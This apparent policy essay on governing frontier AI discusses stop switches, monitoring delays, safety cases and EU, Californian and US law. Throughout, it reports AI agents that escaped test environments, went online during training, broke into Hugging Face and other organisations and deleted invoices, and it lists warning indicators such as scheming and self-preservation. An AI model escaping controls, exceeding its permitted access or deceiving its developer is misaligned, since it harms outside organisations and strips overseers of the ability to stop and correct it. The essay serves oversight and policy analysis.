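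Once a model moves to internal use, employees' copies can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. OpenAI writes that it can't yet rely on good behaviour alone to prevent harm during research, but it relies on good behaviour much more during internal use, on the grounds that the model has by then passed tests of its behaviour. Those tests have the weakness that affects all measurements of propensity, so the monitoring of employees' use has to make up for whatever they miss.

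#### Stopping a run

An early test of OpenAI's reforms came on 20 September, when an agent in training got online and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

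If this alert fell under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI had announced a month earlier, the staff missed the deadline by about two hours. The monitoring had worked and the rule existed, so the failure was in carrying out the stop.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for halting research runs. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the system itself fails. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

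The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the delay. Suppose the September incident happened again, the automatic stop failed again, and staff used their full half hour:

12 minutes to detect + 30 minutes to decide + 35 seconds to halt ≈ 43 minutes

That is far better than 162 minutes. But an agent that took one action every ten seconds would take about 250 actions before anyone gave the order to stop, and only three or four after it. Faster detection and a reliable automatic stop would now help much more than a faster switch.

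#### Pausing and safety cases

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It used the time to find the cause and add blocks in two independent layers. In August it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not met its safety standards.

A pause does little unless people change something before the run restarts, because the same model with the same access is just as dangerous as before. A rule about when to restart is therefore as important as a rule about when to stop. After the July outage, OpenAI restarted its tests within days, and the agents were soon back online.

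A safety case could supply that rule. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Five days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors.

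Altman's standard is therefore stricter than any the company has shown it can meet, unless a "strong case" means much less than a full safety case. A developer could make a useful start by arguing only that an agent can't reach the internet during one run, listing the evidence, and naming the findings that would make the developer stop.

#### Who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders make the final decision to accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Outside organisations test the most capable models before public release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were at the research stage, where the November document relies mainly on OpenAI's own checks.

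OpenAI's November document ties safeguards to the stage a model has reached, which makes it clearer what should happen at a given time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes some safeguards depend partly on what competitors do, and it states more openly what might make the company do less. Both companies wrote their own policies and can rewrite them, so neither policy is strong on verification or durability unless an outside party can enforce it.

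### Which factors the laws reach

Legal requirements already apply to some parts of these policies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's rules and the EU's Code of Practice. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it uses the training compute thresholds set in law to decide which models are covered.

| Measure | Status | What it asks for | Main factors reached |
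|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Binding Act, with a voluntary code for complying with it | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports | Capability, propensity, affordances and oversight |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Published safety frameworks, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Oversight |
| US AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill introduced in September 2025 | Federal evaluation of advanced systems | Capability and propensity |
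| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance published in September 2025 | Grading of risks and continued human control | Deployment context and oversight |

The EU's approach is the broadest. A developer that signs the Code has to consider the Code's lists of capabilities, propensities and affordances when it looks for risks. It has to decide whether the risks are acceptable, and should not go ahead if they aren't. It also has to say who in the company is responsible for managing them, which would help with the duties that Carlucci and colleagues found had no owner. But the Code leaves developers much freedom over how to measure each factor, and nobody yet has a reliable measure of propensity.

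Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

The fine changes developers' incentives. For example, a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €100 million a year by leaving its research models unmonitored. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so monitoring would be cheaper if the developer thought it had more than a one in six chance of paying that fine. Under California's SB 53, the maximum is $1 million for each violation. The developer would save money by not monitoring even if it were certain to pay a fine of that size, so SB 53 has to work mainly through publicity and the information it gives the state.

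In November, California also sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards, according to EconoTimes. A court order could directly set requirements for agents' permissions and monitoring, though only after the escapes had happened.

The US AI Risk Evaluation Act would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced systems. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how the Act defines a loss-of-control scenario. The definition includes a system that departs from established rules or operates beyond its intended scope, so the office agent that deleted forty invoices would arguably qualify. A broad definition helps testers look for early signs, but a reporting rule based on it could overwhelm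 officials with minor cases.

China's framework grades risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and the scale of its use. Scale is a useful addition because ten thousand firms that depend on one model can fail together. The framework also calls for people to keep the final say over important decisions. It is guidance, so it depends on regulators and companies to put it into practice.

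### The gap over internal testing

Many duties in AI law begin when a company sells or releases a model. OpenAI never planned to release the research model responsible for most of the July attack, so Europe's reporting rules may not cover it, as Constantin noted.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. The argument for the exemption is that ExploitGym was a test, OpenAI ran it inside the company, and the model was not for sale.

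The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real servers. But that limit seems to be meant for planned trials, and OpenAI had intended the test to stay in a closed environment. A stronger argument against the exemption is that the Act's duties for the most powerful models cover risks from their "development" as well as their sale. The exemption is also easier to defend for the unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and which OpenAI sells.

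Whatever the courts decide, the exemption is poorly suited to frontier testing. It makes sense for a university group whose experiment can't affect anyone else, but much less sense when the model being tested can break into another company's systems. Lawmakers could instead apply safety duties once a developer gives tools to a model above a certain level of capability, whether or not the developer plans to sell it.

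SB 53 comes closer to this, since it requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Its incident rules are narrower, covering loss of control that causes death or bodily injury and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. An agent that stole data from fifty companies without hurting anyone might fall outside the first category, and prosecutors and developers could dispute whether it fell within the second.

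The Commission has begun to use its powers. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. The requests concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. They cover security, external evaluation and monitoring, so they deal mostly with the opportunity and oversight factors.

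In early December, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip into January. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not announced a formal case by then, so the argument over the exemption remained untested.

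### Warning levels and emergency plans

Other measures take effect once something has started to go wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks and list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. An indicator is something that could signal loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that it is happening. The warning level depends on how many indications there are and where they occur.

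| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is large and hard to contain |

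The July breach is hard to classify because it began in a test, which suggests level 1, but did real damage to another company, which belongs at level 4. The levels are mostly based on the assumption that dangerous behaviour will appear in research first and in products later. That assumption fails when a research model can reach the outside world. A scale based on the harm done and the difficulty of stopping it would classify such cases better.

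A warning level also needs an agreed response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

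A plan might require a developer to tell the regulator within a day at level 3 and to halt the model at level 4. At level 5, the government might ask cloud companies to disconnect the machines involved. Everyone would know their part in advance. The plan would have helped on 27 June only if the alarm had led directly to a pause.

Suppose a developer automatically pauses a run for an hour after every serious alarm. If it gets 500 such alarms a year and 495 are false, it loses 495 hours of work on individual runs to false alarms and makes five useful interventions. That may be worthwhile if one of the five prevents another incident like the one in July. People will still be tempted to weaken the rule after the first hundred false alarms, which is one reason to write it into law or give an outside body a say in changing it.

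#### Who holds the switch

US politicians have made different proposals for who should control an emergency switch for AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order companies to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave control with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. Stan reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials that month to work towards a switch for frontier models and regular checks that it works.

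Large models run in data centres around the world, and companies design these services to survive the loss of any one site, which also makes them harder to stop. The developer may not control every data centre. An off switch is more practical for research runs, which one company can route through one system, than for a model that many businesses already use. Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody can switch off all the copies.

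An official could also misuse government control by shutting down a system for political reasons. A law could let the government order a short halt but require a judge's approval to extend it. The government could then act quickly in an emergency without giving one person lasting control over the technology.

### Independent investigation

Good plans depend on learning what went wrong last time. After the July breach, OpenAI investigated itself with outside advisers and oversight from a board committee, Fortune (2026) reported. METR's separate investigation covered only part of what happened.

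In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report contained almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. METR's report did include the models' words, without which a reader could mistake a deliberate attack for an ordinary security fault. Because OpenAI left out its employees' reasoning, nobody outside the company can tell whether the staff on 27 June lacked information, authority or time.

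Aviation has a better arrangement. In the United States, a public body separate from the aviation regulator investigates crashes, mainly to explain them so that others can prevent the next one. An AI equivalent would need the right to obtain records, conduct interviews and examine the model. Developers would have to start preserving records as soon as the first alarm was raised, because they might otherwise delete them routinely. The investigators could publish the causes and keep dangerous technical details private.

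Incident investigation does well on verification, but it can't prevent the accident being investigated. No one could learn from a loss of control that ends in extinction, so the lessons have to come from smaller incidents. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication and sends disagreements to its Safety Advisory Group. This should make more incidents public, although the group that settles disagreements is part of the company.

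Each factor now has at least one possible lever, and each lever has a weakness that someone else may have to cover.

| Factor | Who can act | Lever | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers and governments | Withhold or slow new models, or limit training compute | Rivals catch up, and better algorithms erode compute limits |
| Propensity | Developers | Train against cheating and give agents a safe way to abandon impossible tasks | The model may learn to hide its behaviour |
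| Affordances and permissions | Developers and companies that use AI | Isolate agents and remove access they don't need | Useful work may require broad access |
| Deployment context | Companies that use AI, and their regulators | Keep agents out of work where failure could spread | Competition encourages wider use |
| Oversight inside the company | Developers | Monitor agents and give staff authority to halt them | Staff may misjudge an alarm or act too late |
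| Oversight from outside | Governments and independent evaluators | Require incident reports, inspections and investigations | Laws may omit internal tests |
| Incentives | Legislators and courts | Impose fines, liability and common rules | Cases are slow, and rules often stop at a border |

### Voluntary action and binding rules

Voluntary action by developers is fast. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the breach, while the Commission was still assessing the company's answers almost five months after the breach. A company can also act on evidence that no lawmaker has seen, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

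Outsiders had no way to judge OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of its model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and argued that such choices need independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Nobody would praise a carmaker for keeping such a car off the road, or leave that decision to the carmaker alone.

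OpenAI wants both industry standards and government requirements. It has promised to develop standards with other companies "with or without government support". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to enact safety and security requirements and to support independent assessments. Most of the argument is therefore about how much power the rules should give governments, and who should have to prove what.

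In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in the US Congress. The Next Web describes three provisions that bear on enforcement: evaluators would not need a licence, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

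The court test would protect developers from arbitrary or political decisions, but it would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas Altman's standard would put it on the company. Suppose the evidence on a new model is consistent with anything from a 0.1% to a 5% chance of catastrophe, and no available test can narrow the range. The government could not show that catastrophe was imminent, so under the bill the company could release the model. The company could not make a strong case that the model was safe either, so under Altman's standard it should not have trained the model.

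Tests of propensity are so unreliable that cases like this may be common, and who bears the burden of proof could decide most of them. The company is usually better able to supply evidence than a government that has to ask for each document, because it has the training records, the monitoring data and the staff who built the model.

Licensing evaluators matters less if the government chooses the evaluator, because a developer that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. Licensing would set a minimum standard, but a slow licensing office could leave too few evaluators for the number of new models.

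Developers and governments could also share responsibility. Since the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988, operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write a safety case, an argument that the platform is safe, and get the regulator to accept it. The operator supplies the detailed knowledge but can't approve its own argument. AI developers could follow the same procedure before a large training run and update the case as their methods change. The regulator would need enough experts to recognise a bad argument, and few such experts work outside the companies.

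Anthropic told critics that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters particularly for internal testing, because SB 53 is one of the few laws that plainly covers a developer's internal use of its models. A federal law that overrode SB 53 without imposing a similar duty would leave American regulators with less information about internal testing, the stage at which the July breach began.
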